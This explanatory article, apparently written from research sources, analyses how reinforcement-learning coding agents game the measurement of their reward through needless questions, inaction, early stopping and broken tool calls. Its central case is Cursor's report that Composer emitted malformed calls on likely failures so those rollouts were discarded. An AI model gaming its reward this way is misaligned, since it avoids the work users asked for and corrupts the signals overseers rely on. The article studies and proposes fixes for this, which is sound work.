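# How AI agents game the measurement of their reward: needless questions, avoided risks, broken tool calls and speed

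## How an agent's work becomes a reward number

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, uses the software around it to take an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it ends its turn. Companies train such agents partly by reinforcement learning (RL), a method of trial and error. The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high reward more frequent.

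The reward number can come from test suites, timers, parsers and logs of what users kept or deleted, and any of these can mismeasure the work. An agent can therefore raise its reward by doing the task better or by changing what these tools record without improving the work. The training algorithm receives the same number either way. Much of the public evidence about this kind of gaming comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions.

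### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer types into Cursor's editor that the invoice page shows the wrong month. Software called the harness passes this request to the model, offers it tools, runs the ones it calls, and returns the results. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tools let the model read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase or the web.

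To open a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the harness parses the message and carries it out. If the model names a tool that does not exist or garbles the arguments, the call is invalid and the model gets an error. Other calls fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, with separate classes for bad arguments, timeouts, outages at outside vendors and calls aborted by users. A training rule that penalizes every failed call alike will sometimes penalize the model for a vendor's outage.

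In the invoice case, the model reads two files, finds that the code counts months from zero, changes one line, runs the tests and writes a closing message. The whole attempt, from prompt to last action, is called a rollout.

In simulated RL, the agent works on prepared tasks in a copy of the working environment, and Cursor rewards the resulting code for correctness, succinctness and conformance to good engineering practice. In real-time RL, Cursor's name for training on live use, there is no prepared answer key, so the reward is based on the developer's reaction. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Code in the editor turns the user's interactions into signals, and data pipelines carry them to the training system. That system distils the signals into rewards and computes new weights (the numbers that determine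 the model's behaviour), and Cursor deploys the updated model.

Heule and Katz describe one such signal, the "Keep Rate", which is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read the user's replies to judge whether the user was satisfied. A developer who moves on to the next feature probably was, and one who pastes in an error trace was not. Cursor uses both measures to compare versions of its harness. It is unclear whether they also enter Composer's reward, since Jackson and colleagues give no formula and say only that part of the reward comes from the model's edits. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source counterpart to Cursor's arrangement, in which one component collects requests, responses and accept-or-reject feedback, another computes rewards from the feedback,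 and a third updates the model.

Reward instrumentation here means everything that turns the agent's actions and the user's reaction into a number. It includes routine details, such as the rule for handling a missing log entry or a rollout that cannot be graded. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit any point in this process, from data collection to reward logic.

### What the number does to the model

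A model in training is a policy: for each situation it gives every possible action a probability. Policy gradient methods, the family that Cursor uses, let the policy act with some randomness, look at the rewards, and shift the probabilities accordingly. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) boils the update down to a single product. With the usual choice of score it reads:

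$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad A = R - b$$

Here θ is the model's weights and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes the action more likely. The advantage A is the reward R minus a baseline b, which is the expected average reward. The update makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the size of A sets how far the weights move.

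Suppose an agent has just fixed the invoice bug and is equally likely to run the tests, which earns a reward of 0.8, or finish at once, which earns 0.4. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. In the simplest such policy, the model has one adjustable score per action, and the gap between the scores determines the probabilities. At even odds, the gradient is +0.5 for the score of the action taken and −0.5 for the other. If the agent runs the tests, an update with a step size of one adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the score for testing and subtracts 0.1 from the score for finishing, which raises the probability of testing from 50% to about 55%. If the agent finishes at once, the negative advantage reverses both signs, so the update again raises the probability of testing by the same amount. The expected reward is now about 0.62, which makes the baseline for the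 next update slightly higher.

Finishing at once earned a positive reward here, but training still discouraged it because the reward was below the baseline. Only the difference from the baseline counts, so a reward of zero is seldom neutral. If an agent usually gets −0.5, a zero is an advantage of +0.5, and training will encourage whatever produced it.

The baseline that makes the updates least noisy is the expected reward for the particular prompt, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). A common way to estimate it is to run several rollouts on one prompt and compare each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Composer 2's simulated training also samples a group of rollouts per prompt. Live use rarely allows this because a developer normally makes a request once, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else.

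An agent usually receives one reward for the whole rollout. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a model that calls an unavailable tool, receives an error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so training hardly discourages it. A bad call matters more if it ends the rollout or removes it from the data, because it then determines what happens to everything else the agent did.

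### Reward hacking

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split its code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity metric. Such metrics commonly count the branches inside each function. If the model splits one tangled function into eight, each piece scores well, but the code is no better, because a programmer now has to jump between eight places to follow the logic.

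Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, as with the complexity metric, and the remedy is to reward something else. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, and the remedy is to fix the environment. Gaming the instrumentation doesn't fit neatly into either kind. The rule for grading an edit may be sensible but may never be applied, because the agent has reached a state where there is no edit to grade.

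### Scored, defaulted or dropped

When designers have not observed a rollout's outcome, they have three options. They can score the rollout anyway, by finding more evidence or by treating such cases as failures. They can enter a default value, typically zero. Or they can drop the rollout from the update, which is called masking, so that training neither encourages nor discourages it.

All three assign a value to an outcome that nobody observed. A default of zero treats the outcome as worth zero. Dropping the rollout treats the outcome as worth exactly the baseline, because a rollout that produces no update has the same direct effect as one with an advantage of zero.

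Suppose an agent receives a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. It succeeds on 70% of its tasks overall, for an average reward of 0.4, but would succeed only 20% of the time on one hard task, for an average of −0.6. It also has a way to avoid being graded, which it uses too rarely to change these averages.

| On the hard task, the agent | Advantage if the baseline is the average over all tasks (0.4) | Advantage if the baseline is the average for this task (−0.6) |
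|---|---|---|
| makes an honest attempt (on average) | −1.0 | 0 |
| avoids the grade, recorded as zero | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| avoids the grade, dropped | no update | no update |
| avoids the grade, scored as a failure | −1.4 | −0.4 |

With a default reward of zero, avoidance scores 0.6 higher than an honest attempt under either baseline. A dropped rollout has no direct effect on training, but under the overall baseline, training makes honest attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to avoidance. Under a task-specific baseline, honest attempts average zero relative to the baseline, so dropping doesn't have this effect. Only the method in the last row makes avoidance worse than trying under both baselines.

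Reinforcement learning theory has a formal version of this problem. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study settings in which a "monitor" between the task and the agent returns either a number or a symbol that marks the reward as unobservable. They distinguish this from sparse rewards, where most readings are zero but every zero is a real reading. The agent's own actions can also affect whether the monitor returns a number.

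*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a human supervisor who gives the rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would have judged the work the same way. The framework assumes a truthful monitor, which either passes on the real reward or hides it. A training system that records a hidden reward as zero breaks that assumption.

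Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In their toy example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to an outcome the agent can never see, either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough tries, the agent treats the third path as if it led to a snake. The agent therefore gains nothing by hiding an outcome, but it also misses the treasure if the treasure was there. A training rule built on the same pessimism would penalise an agent for a vendor's outage or for a question the user was glad to get.

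A default reward can distort an agent's behavior even when nobody chose it deliberately. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward for resembling an expert, and found that common algorithms implicitly gave zero reward to everything after the end of an episode. This encourages the agent to end the episode early if the rewards along the way are negative, and to prolong it if they are positive. In the paper's three-state example, the expert walks straight to the goal in two steps, which earns about 0.77. A route that turns back once before finishing earns about 1.06, so an agent that copies the expert exactly earns less than one that takes the detour.

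They fixed this by learning a value for the state after the end instead of assuming one. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, notes that when the bias happens to suit the task, performance looks better than it should, and an ordinary benchmark score will hide the fault.

A language-model agent has several exits from being scored on its work:

- It can make an unusable tool call, after which there may be nothing to grade, or the training code may throw the example away.
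- It can ask the user a question, so that a reward computed from edits has no edit to examine.
- It can do nothing, or do less. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, learns when to stay silent from a scheme that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate with a reward of zero for showing no suggestion.
- It can stop early, before further steps bring further costs or chances of error.
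- It can run past the length limit, leaving an unfinished attempt that the designers must either count as a failure or mask.

Most of these behaviors are sometimes right, so a designer cannot simply forbid them. For example, an agent should ask a question when a request is ambiguous and stop promptly when a task is finished.

Descriptions of this behaviour tend to make it sound like scheming. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that a broken tool call would spare it a negative reward, and that it emitted such calls "deliberately". These words are best read as shorthand, not as evidence of intent. Rollouts containing broken tool calls came out ahead under the reward, and the updates made such calls more common. Dharna and colleagues describe game-playing agents that piled up points by killing monsters near the entrance of a dungeon instead of pursuing the quest, and say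 the agents did not know this was undesirable. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues more generally that reward shapes a model's habits of computation without necessarily becoming the model's goal. Counting broken tool calls also doesn't show which motive, if any, lies behind them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that quite different motivations can all produce behaviour that training favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists some of them, including aiming at reward itself, seeking influence for the sake of a distant goal, and following a patchwork of learned proxies.

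## Cursor Tab: a zero reward for silence that worked

Cursor's illustrative reward scheme for its autocomplete model, Tab, gave zero reward when the model made no suggestion. That was a sound choice, so the scheme is a useful comparison for cases where a zero reward caused problems.

Tab makes single predictions, unlike an agent. Whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts the user's next action. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the user can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and many of them have no good prediction. For example, a programmer who has just opened an empty file could write almost anything. Jain and co-authors argue that the model should show nothing in such cases, because wrong suggestions distract people.

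One way to get this restraint is to put a second, smaller model in front of the main one. In *copilot internals* (2022), Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the editor extension for GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, and found such a filter. It computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, the extension did not call the main model. Cursor instead used policy gradient training to teach the Tab model itself when to suggest nothing, since that model already had a detailed internal representation of the code.

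### The 25% rule

Suppose the designers want Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain and co-authors show that three rewards achieve this: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Silence always earns zero, so a model that maximizes reward shows the 40% suggestion and withholds the 10% one.

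The same reasoning works for any gain a from an acceptance and any cost c of a rejection. Showing the suggestion pays when

$$ap - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

If a designer thinks a bad suggestion hurts as much as a good one helps, then a = c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. The suggestion with a 40% chance now loses 0.2 on average, so the model should withhold it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to c, so rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same 25% threshold as Cursor's 0.75 and −0.25.

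Medicine has the same rule. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a doctor should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds L/(L + P), where P is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and L is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The paper describes the ratio of harm to benefit as typically subjective and says it varies between clinicians and between patients.

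The zero reward for silence is a setting that affects the threshold too. If silence earned s instead, the threshold would be (c + s)/(a + c). With Cursor's other two numbers, a bonus of 0.1 for silence would raise the threshold to 35%, and a penalty of 0.1 would lower it to 15%. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the threshold, because it lowers all three rewards by the same amount.

In the update formula that Jain and co-authors give, the raw reward multiplies the gradient, so a request with a reward of zero contributes nothing to the update. The model instead learns to stay silent from the suggestions it shows. Each rejection makes that suggestion less likely in similar situations, and some of the lost probability shifts to staying silent. The formula also requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to deploy each new version to users before the next update. Deploying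 a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

The resulting model, which Cursor made the default in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor did not publish the accept rates themselves. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

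JetBrains, another maker of code editors, reports that users accept about 30% of its completions. At that rate, users would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from Cursor's old model and rejected 700. The new model would show 790 suggestions instead of 1,000, and users would accept about 303 and reject about 487. Programmers would get about the same amount of help with roughly 30% fewer unwanted interruptions.

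GitHub has published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which also predict a programmer's next change. The figures come from A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and compare each 2025 release with the version then in use. The last column below multiplies the two changes, again treating both as relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied number of acceptances |
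|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's April release had the smallest gain in accept rate but by far the largest gain in accepted suggestions.

The new Tab model may withhold some suggestions that users would have accepted, even if better predictions elsewhere keep the total number of acceptances steady. Cursor's figures can't show whether this happens, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. The figures also leave out the length of the accepted suggestions and whether users kept the code.

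JetBrains has better evidence on the downside of showing fewer completions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that hide completions users seem unlikely to accept. In tests on three programming languages, with between 157 and 278 users each, the filters raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%. The share of all newly written code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, although these drops were not statistically significant.

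A larger test, with about 3,500 users, examined a second model that decides whether to request a completion. Both groups already had the filter. With the second model, the accept rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from completions fell by 2.4%, this time a significant drop. The second model apparently prevented some completions that people would have used, though not many.

Such losses are awkward to measure directly. To train a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one for some users, because otherwise the data would contain only the completions that the old filter let through. Switching it off makes the product noticeably worse, so the company collects less of this data than it would like.

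A model can also stay silent too often. In its first attempt at next edit suggestions, GitHub trained a model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. In practice, it performed worse than a general-purpose language model with no special training.

### Accept rate as a target

A model can also raise its accept rate by suggesting only what is easy. GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company says in *The road to better completions* that it later realized this could favour many simple, short suggestions.

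Cursor's illustrative reward has the same weakness. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance earns 0.70 on average, while a complete function with a 50% chance earns 0.25, even though the function would save far more typing. The reward Cursor used in practice was more complicated. It accounted for the size of a suggestion and the possibility that the model would jump to another place in the code and show more suggestions there. Cursor has not published the formula.

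GitHub responded by also optimizing for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. Thakkar's examination of the 2022 extension shows one way to check this. At intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after a user accepted a suggestion, the extension compared it with the code around the insertion point and counted it as still present if less than about half of the wording had changed. GitHub reports that its newer completion model delivers 20% more accepted-and-retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

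Rewarding length can lead to padding. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions full of comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary commentary. The acceptance rate still has some value as a measure. De Moor and colleagues cite research that links it strongly to how productive programmers feel, though they also cite studies that question whether programmers who feel faster actually work faster.

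Cognition took a different approach with the autocomplete model in its Windsurf editor. *Windsurf Tab v2* points out that a company can raise the accept rate by requiring more confidence before each prediction. At the extreme, the result is a model that makes one prediction an hour, which the post calls "Captain Obvious". Cognition therefore held the frequency of predictions constant and aimed to increase the total amount of code the model helps people write.

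It also found that some users called a model "too aggressive" while others called the same model "not bold enough". In terms of the threshold rule, these users weigh interruptions against useful suggestions differently, so no single threshold suits them all. Cognition added a setting that lets each user choose.

### What counts as a rejection

The threshold rule assumes that the training system knows whether the user accepted the suggestion, so somebody has to write code to determine this. RLinf's reproduction of Cursor's method modifies Continue, an open-source coding assistant, to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, the instructions for running the system, treats these reports as positive and negative feedback.

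Under this rule, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer answers the phone, likes the suggested line but types it out by hand, or spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before deciding to use it.

Such errors change the threshold the designer chose. If the log records one in five acceptances as rejections, a suggestion with a true acceptance chance of p appears to have a chance of 0.8p, and the model will show it only if p is above 0.25/0.8, or about 31%. The errors probably affect long suggestions most because those take longer to read, which would again push the model towards short ones.

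*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) defines a "blind rejection" as one that comes within 0.3 seconds, usually before the programmer has had time to read the suggestion. A model trained on these would learn to avoid code that programmers had rejected without reading. When the system showed suggestions without delay, blind rejections made up 8.7% of all rejections. A fixed delay before each suggestion cut the figure to 1.3%, and a delay that adapted to the user's behaviour cut it to 0.36%.

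Sourcegraph, which makes the coding assistant Cody, leaves unread suggestions out of its statistics. According to Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics*, a suggestion counts only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds or the user accepted it. Counting quick acceptances but not other brief suggestions inflates the acceptance rate. If 100 suggestions each appear for half a second and the user accepts five, the log contains five suggestions and five acceptances, which gives a rate of 100% instead of 5%.

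RLinf's published results do not include a test of its 10-second rule. The team did not have enough real users, so it had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10. On 1,000 test samples, training raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Programmers might have preferred different completions from the ones the AI judge scored highly.

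### Why zero was safe here

The user loses little when Tab shows nothing. The programmer hasn't asked for anything and keeps typing, and the model gets another chance at the next keystroke. Zero is therefore close to the true value of showing nothing. Cursor's designers also started from the minimum acceptance chance they wanted and picked rewards to match, so they intended the model to be quieter.

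Both conditions can fail when a person has asked for something. If a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug and it only asks a needless question, the programmer still has the bug. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact may be no better off if it answers "I don't know".

If Cursor's gain of 0.75 and penalty of 0.25 stay the same, but leaving the bug unfixed harms the programmer by 0.2, the reward for inaction should be −0.2. Under the threshold formula, the agent should then attempt any fix with more than a 5% chance of success. If the training system records inaction as zero, the threshold stays at 25%, and the agent learns to avoid tasks with a 5% to 25% chance of success, even though the programmer would want it to try them.

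## Broken tool calls in Cursor's Composer

Cursor also trains Composer on live use, where its rule for handling examples without a score backfired. The model began breaking its own tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. In each cycle of real-time RL, Cursor logs billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses those rewards to update the weights. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to make sure that it has not become significantly worse at anything. One of these suites is CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting that lets Cursor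 choose the model, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, Cursor wants the training data to come from the version it is training. User feedback is noisy, so training needs large batches, and older data would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. The schedule also depends on quick feedback, which usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit because most sessions are short.

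In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains that live training comes last, after simulated RL has taught the model to reason and call tools. This is because people will not use a bad model, and without users there is no feedback to train on.

Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of the method on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Edit persistence also misses broken tool calls that stop the agent from editing, because they leave no edit for the user to delete.

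SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026, and the editor became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### What happened

According to Cursor's very short account, its training code originally discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks where it would probably fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

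Suppose the bug in the earlier invoice example is much harder than an off-by-one month. An honest attempt will probably produce a bad edit, which the developer will delete, and the deletion will become a negative reward. If the model instead writes a call with a missing argument and gets no further, the developer is just as dissatisfied. But the training code deletes the example because the call is invalid, so the developer's reaction doesn't become a negative reward.

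Dropping unparsable data is ordinary practice, so the discard rule was a natural one to write. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained models to call tools using existing datasets and removed examples with invalid calls or inconsistent formatting, which reduced one source from 10,500 single-turn examples to 8,183. This filtering gave the new model no incentive to produce broken calls, because other models had written the examples beforehand and it couldn't affect which ones were kept. In live RL, the model writes its own training data, so its behavior affects what is discarded.

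Some teams also discard some of the model's own rollouts to keep training stable. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve math problems by writing and running code over several turns. The output of the code often looks unlike the text a model learned from, and after reading it the model sometimes drifts into improbable, garbled text. Training on that text can produce updates so large that they ruin the model. Xue and colleagues therefore drop every rollout that contains a "void turn", a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. With this filter, training was stable, and a model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.5 on a set of competition problems, compared with 22.1 for a baseline trained on text alone.

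### Why a dropped rollout counts as average

Cursor hasn't published its reward formula or its baseline, so the numbers in this derivation are invented. In the hard task from earlier, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, so with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, an honest attempt averages −0.6. The agent can either try the task or emit a broken tool call.

As in the earlier example, give the model one adjustable score, z, per action, and let p be the probability that it tries. With a step size of η, the average effect of an update on the gap between the two scores is

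$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(z_{\text{try}} - z_{\text{break}})\right] = 2\eta\, p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{try}} - A_{\text{break}})$$

The model moves toward trying if the difference between the two advantages is positive, and toward the broken call if it is negative.

When the training system scores both trying and making a broken call, the baseline b cancels out of the difference between their scores, which then depends only on the two rewards. When the system drops the broken call, the effect is the same as giving that call a reward of b, so the difference becomes the average reward for trying minus b.

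With a baseline of 0, the difference is −0.6, so honest attempts become less likely and broken calls more likely, even though nothing rewards a broken call directly. If the agent starts by breaking 2% of its calls on such tasks, and each update follows the average with a step size of one, that share reaches 50% after about 50 updates.

If a broken call instead scores −1, the difference is −0.6 − (−1) = +0.4, and the agent moves toward trying. It moves in that direction for any baseline and any task with some chance of success.

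However, the penalty has to be large enough. A broken call that scored only −0.2 would still be better than an attempt worth −0.6, and the agent would do better to break its calls on any task with less than a 40% chance of success. Cursor has not said how large a penalty its negative examples receive.

### How the baseline changes the incentive

With broken calls dropped, trying wins when its average reward is above the baseline. If s is the chance of success, that condition is

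$$2s - 1 > b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s > \frac{1+b}{2}$$

With a baseline of 0, the threshold is a 50% success rate. The agent keeps trying on tasks it solves more often than that and learns to break its calls on the rest, which matches the selective pattern Cursor described.

The earlier baseline was 0.4, the average over all tasks for an agent that solves 70% of them. With that baseline, the threshold rises to 70%. The table shows the advantage of trying minus the advantage of the broken call, so positive numbers favor trying.

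| Chance of success | Broken call dropped, baseline 0 | Broken call dropped, baseline 0.4 | Broken call scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| 90% | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.8 |

The overall baseline strengthens the pressure on the hard task and extends it to a task that the agent solves more than half the time.

The problem can get worse if the system computes that average only from the rollouts it keeps. If there are five equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the average is 70%, so the agent gains by breaking calls on the two hardest kinds. Once those are gone from the data, the average rises to 80%, and the agent gains by breaking calls on the 70% tasks too. That raises the average to 85%, so the agent drops the 80% tasks as well and attempts only the easiest kind. The training data then shows a success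 rate of 90%, but the share of all tasks that the agent completes has fallen from 70% to 18%. A real system would probably fail its regression tests long before that, but each step toward that point gives the agent the same incentive to avoid harder tasks.

A baseline for each task largely removes the problem. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts at the hard task, and the system drops one because it contains a broken call. Of the other 15, three succeed and 12 fail, for an average reward of −0.6. Each success then has an advantage of +1.6 and each failure −0.4, which sum to zero across the 15 attempts. Training favors the approaches that worked, with no net encouragement of the broken call. It doesn't discourage the broken call either, so broken calls that arise for other reasons can persist. Xue and colleagues compare rollouts on the same problem in roughly this way, which may be why dropping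 void turns did no visible harm in their experiments.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, said that a live request gives only one attempt, while a simulation might run 16 or 128 to compare. Cursor could train another model to predict the reward for each request and use the prediction as the baseline, but it has not said whether it does. When the interviewer asked about the reward signal, Cassano would not discuss it. The incident is some evidence that Cursor had no accurate baseline for each task, because if it had, dropping the broken calls should have done little harm.

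### Other ways to handle a malformed call

The most forgiving option is to return an error and let the agent continue. This suits users, but in training it can reward the mistake. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on 160 coding tasks that it could sometimes solve, to test whether it would retain what it learned. One public training recipe, Prime-RL, let the harness answer an invalid call with a hint. If the agent went on to fix the bug, the update reinforced everything it had done, including the invalid call. The success rate rose to about 70% but had collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks.

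Liu and colleagues then ended a rollout with zero reward if it made an invalid or repeated call or used up its budget. Training now reached 74.5%, but started to collapse at the 42nd pass, again with formatting problems. They attribute this to the parser, the program that turns the model's text into a tool call. Parsers silently repair many malformed calls, which then run and can earn reward like any other.

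To see how common this was, they fed 13 malformed turns to several public training systems. Prime-RL still executed a call for eight of them, and two other systems, slime and miles, did so for ten. Sometimes the repair changed the action. One turn supplied the same argument twice, first with a command to list files and then with one to delete a folder, and the parsers that read this format kept the delete command.

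When Liu and colleagues also checked the model's raw text before parsing, training did not collapse and held at around 80%, although a rerun stayed below 60%. A separate set of engineering fixes raised the result to about 96%, but the fixes by themselves did not stop the two more lenient schemes from collapsing again. The experiment is good evidence that malformed calls can spread when training fails to penalize them. They spread here because they were part of successful rollouts, whereas at Cursor they hid failures.

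Cursor has a similar policy in its simulated training, where it checks tool arguments more strictly than in the product. Users benefit when the harness fixes a faulty call, but if it always did so during training, the model would have little incentive to write calls correctly.

Ending the run with a reward of zero deters broken tool calls only if zero is the lowest possible reward. Liu and colleagues give 1 for a solved task and 0 for everything else, so a broken call earns the same as a failure. The reward for Cognition's code-search model, described in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025), also cannot fall below zero. If success earned +1 and failure −1, a broken call would score higher than a failure, and the agent would gain by breaking its calls whenever its chance of success was under 50%.

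Even the 0-to-1 scheme doesn't penalize every broken call. Liu and colleagues train on several attempts per task and leave out any group in which every attempt earned the same reward, so a broken call goes unpenalized if the agent fails every attempt at the task. In their full-scale runs, they limit this by retiring a task after the agent fails all eight attempts three times in a row.

Another approach is to add a bonus for correct format. Zhang and colleagues compared two such schemes with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only if the format, the tool and every argument are correct. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of tool calls, separately for synthetic requests and requests from real use.

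| Reward | Synthetic requests | Real requests |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 89.25% | 80.38% |
| Partial credit of 0.2 for format | 87.83% | 79.64% |
| Partial credit of 0.2 for format and 0.2 for the tool's name | 88.54% | 76.61% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results of the all-or-nothing reward to less reward hacking, since partial credit can reward a model for a call that looks right but doesn't work. They show no examples of this. On real requests, the format bonus alone lowered performance by less than a point, and most of the drop appeared only when they added credit for the tool's name. These results are therefore weak evidence against format bonuses themselves.

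Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, found a clearer case of one reward component offsetting another in an assistant for financial advisers. The reward added up separate scores for choosing tools and filling in their parameters, so good parameters could make up for a wrong tool. Multiplying the scores instead, so that a wrong tool made the product zero, cut the tool error rate from 22% to 15%.

A designer can also subtract a penalty for bad format, as *SENTINEL* (2026) does for malformed calls. If every rollout gets a score, a bonus of 0.2 for valid format has the same effect as a penalty of 0.2 for invalid format, because subtracting the baseline removes the constant difference between them. Neither would have helped Cursor while its code was discarding the examples, because a penalty has no effect on a rollout that is left out of the update.

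Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. A language model writes one token at a time, and the software can block every token that would break the required syntax. If the grammar includes the list of available tools, the model also cannot name a tool that doesn't exist. But a call with correct syntax can still request a missing file or run a pointless command. If any of these errors counted as invalid, an agent trained under the old discard rule would still have an incentive to make them, because it could avoid the penalty for failing a task.

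For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a training method that does not use the reward. When the model calls a tool that is not available, Cursor inserts a short reminder at that point listing the available tools. With the reminder, the model gives less probability to the wrong tool and more to a valid one. Cursor then trains the model, on that turn only, to produce those probabilities without the reminder. This suits an isolated mistake in a long session, but it does not settle what reward the other turns should get if the bad call ended the rollout.

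### When the software is at fault

Counting every failed call as negative would also penalize the model for outages. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw many partial or full outages in the services that ran the model and its environments. Such penalties add noise and can teach the model the wrong behavior.

Suppose web search raises an agent's chance of success on some task from 50% to 60%, but the search service is down a fifth of the time. If success scores +1 and both failures and outages score −1, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04 with search and 0 without it, so the agent learns to avoid a useful tool.

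Dropping these rollouts is safer than dropping malformed calls, because the agent cannot cause an outage, but it can still choose which tools to call. On the task with a 20% chance of success, suppose search doesn't help but is down a fifth of the time. If the agent calls it anyway, a fifth of its rollouts will be dropped, which improves its average from −0.6 to −0.48 with a baseline of 0. Timeouts are even harder to classify, because they can be caused by a vendor's slow server or by the agent starting a command that never finishes.

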